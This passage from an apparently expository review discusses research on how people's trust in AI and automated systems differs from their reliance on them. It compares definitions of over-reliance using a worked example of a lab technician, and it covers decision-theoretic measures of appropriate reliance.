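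Experienced users may also like a system without wanting to depend on it. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) had 134 industrial decision-makers answer questions about factory data using either a conventional dashboard or a chat program based on a language model. The chat program reduced mental workload overall and made the simpler tasks faster, but neither system was consistently more accurate. Participants did not prefer the chat program as the only basis for later decisions. The researchers asked about this intended reliance after participants had used the system, but did not measure whether they later acted on it.

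### When trust and reliance do not match

The clearest mismatches between trust and reliance come from older experiments. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi et al., 2024) describes one in which Bauhs and Cooke (1994) gave people information about an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. The information brought people's confidence in the system closer to its actual reliability, but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The intervention therefore met the usual standard for trust but failed as a way to improve decisions.

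In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, people did not choose between automatic and manual work as Lee and Moray's model predicts. One group had a system that was much better than they were at telling two kinds of case apart. On a standard measure of this ability, the system scored 2.6 and the people scored 1.79. If both kinds of case were equally common and both types of error equally likely, these scores would mean about 90 and 81 per cent correct. Yet people's trust in the system (3.35) was no higher than their confidence in themselves (3.48), and they used the system too little.

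This is consistent with the model. But another group relied to some extent on a less capable system, even though they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. They may have treated it as a second opinion. A person who thinks she is right more often than a colleague can still learn from his view, especially when she is unsure of her own. Automatic control of a pump can't be used this way, because the pump has to be on either automatic or manual.

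### What studies mean by calibrated trust

Researchers can detect a mismatch of this kind only if they measure trust and reliance separately, and many do not. Wischnewski and colleagues' survey of trust calibration included studies that assessed trust by questionnaire, physiological signals or behaviour. One study in the survey might therefore report better calibrated trust because people's ratings followed the system's reliability, and another because people switched the system off at the right times. Bauhs and Cooke had defined trust calibration as the relation between a user's reliance and a system's reliability, without mentioning the user's attitude.

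*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) reports an experiment that used behaviour as a measure of trust, so its results are evidence about reliance and performance but not necessarily about trust. Participants inspected roads for potholes, either manually or by leaving the job to a drone. In bad weather the drone became less accurate than they were, and an indicator showed them that its reliability had dropped. People who received no further prompt kept using it, and the researchers concluded that they "over-trusted" it. They may have, but they might also have overlooked the indicator or found manual inspection too much work. Prompts helped people tell potholes from sound road in bad weather, although overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

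Mehrotra and colleagues found no single definition of appropriate trust. Some researchers define it as a match between how well a person thinks a system performs and how well it actually performs, and others confuse it with appropriate reliance. Mehrotra and colleagues propose sorting the definitions by whether they concern beliefs, intentions or actions, which resembles Lee and See's scheme.

Definitions based only on behaviour also conflict. Figliè and colleagues list three ways to decide that someone relies on a system too much. Applied to the technician with the milk samples, they give different answers:

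| She relies too much if she accepts ... | Her figures | Too much? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| advice more often than the advice is right | 77.5% accepted, 75% right | Yes |
| wrong advice more often than right advice | 40% of wrong, 90% of right | No |
| wrong advice when she was right at first more often than right advice when she was wrong at first | 25% and 70% | No |

She is over-reliant by the first definition, although she makes better decisions with the program than either would make alone. Her acceptance rate is high because she and the program often agree, and the first definition counts that agreement as reliance.

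In *Quantifying Calibration*, Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025) plan to put trust, reliance and capability on comparable scales using a game in which people sort puzzle pieces and can hand any share of the work to a robot called Otto. Otto can sort 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the pieces in time, depending on the round. The game pauses every 20 pieces for players to answer questions about their trust.

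Measuring reliance and capability on comparable scales would help, but the best level of reliance may not equal the system's capability. The game sets each player's workload so that she can sort 80 of 100 pieces by herself. If Otto sorts half of the pieces she gives it, she should hand over only the 20 she can't sort, so that 90 are sorted in total. If she matched her reliance to Otto's 50 per cent capability and handed over 50 pieces, the total would fall to 75.

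Better measures alone would not show whether these results apply to people at work. The 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed contained 61 laboratory and 40 online studies but no field studies, and only eight of the laboratory studies explicitly recruited experts.

### Whether to aim at reliance instead of trust

Some researchers want to stop using trust to judge whether people use AI well. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that measures of trust do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. They reason that trust is a broad impression of a system, whereas appropriate reliance requires judging each piece of advice. A person may trust a system highly because it agrees with her, or distrust it and have to use it anyway.

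Trust can still be relevant to reliance if their argument is right. In the 2026 language-model experiment, trust questionnaire scores predicted how often people followed advice. But higher trust in a system as a whole should make people accept more of both its right and its wrong advice, which would raise one of Schemmer's ratios and lower the other. To raise both ratios, people have to get better at telling right advice from wrong.

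If the technician accepted the program's verdict in a random half of disagreements, she would average 29 right decisions on her 40 samples. Persuading her to trust the program completely would raise this to 30. If she could always tell whether she or the program was right, she would reach 38. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance and offers one based on decision theory, which separates the loss from relying too much or too little from losses with other causes. In this example, the wrong level of reliance loses one right decision, and failing to tell good advice from bad loses eight.

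Reliance is therefore the better target when people judge a series of recommendations and researchers know the right answers. But it is not easy to improve. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found that interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six.

Researchers can't calculate the ratios when a question has no agreed right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) concerns personal and moral advice, where researchers often cannot say that someone was wrong to follow a recommendation. They can still ask why she followed it, and according to the paper, people may accept advice despite having reservations about the system. Laboratory studies also usually show people the advice for every decision. At work, a person who distrusts a program may never open it, and a score based on the advice she saw would miss this.

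Trust also helps explain a poor score. Two technicians might each correct only 40 per cent of their mistakes when the program gives them the right answer. The first believes the program is little better than guessing. The second knows it is right three times out of four, but she is as sure of her wrong answers as of her right ones, so she cannot tell when she needs its help. Seeing the program's record might help the first technician, but the second already knows it. She needs practice at recognising contaminated samples, or a display that points out what she has overlooked.
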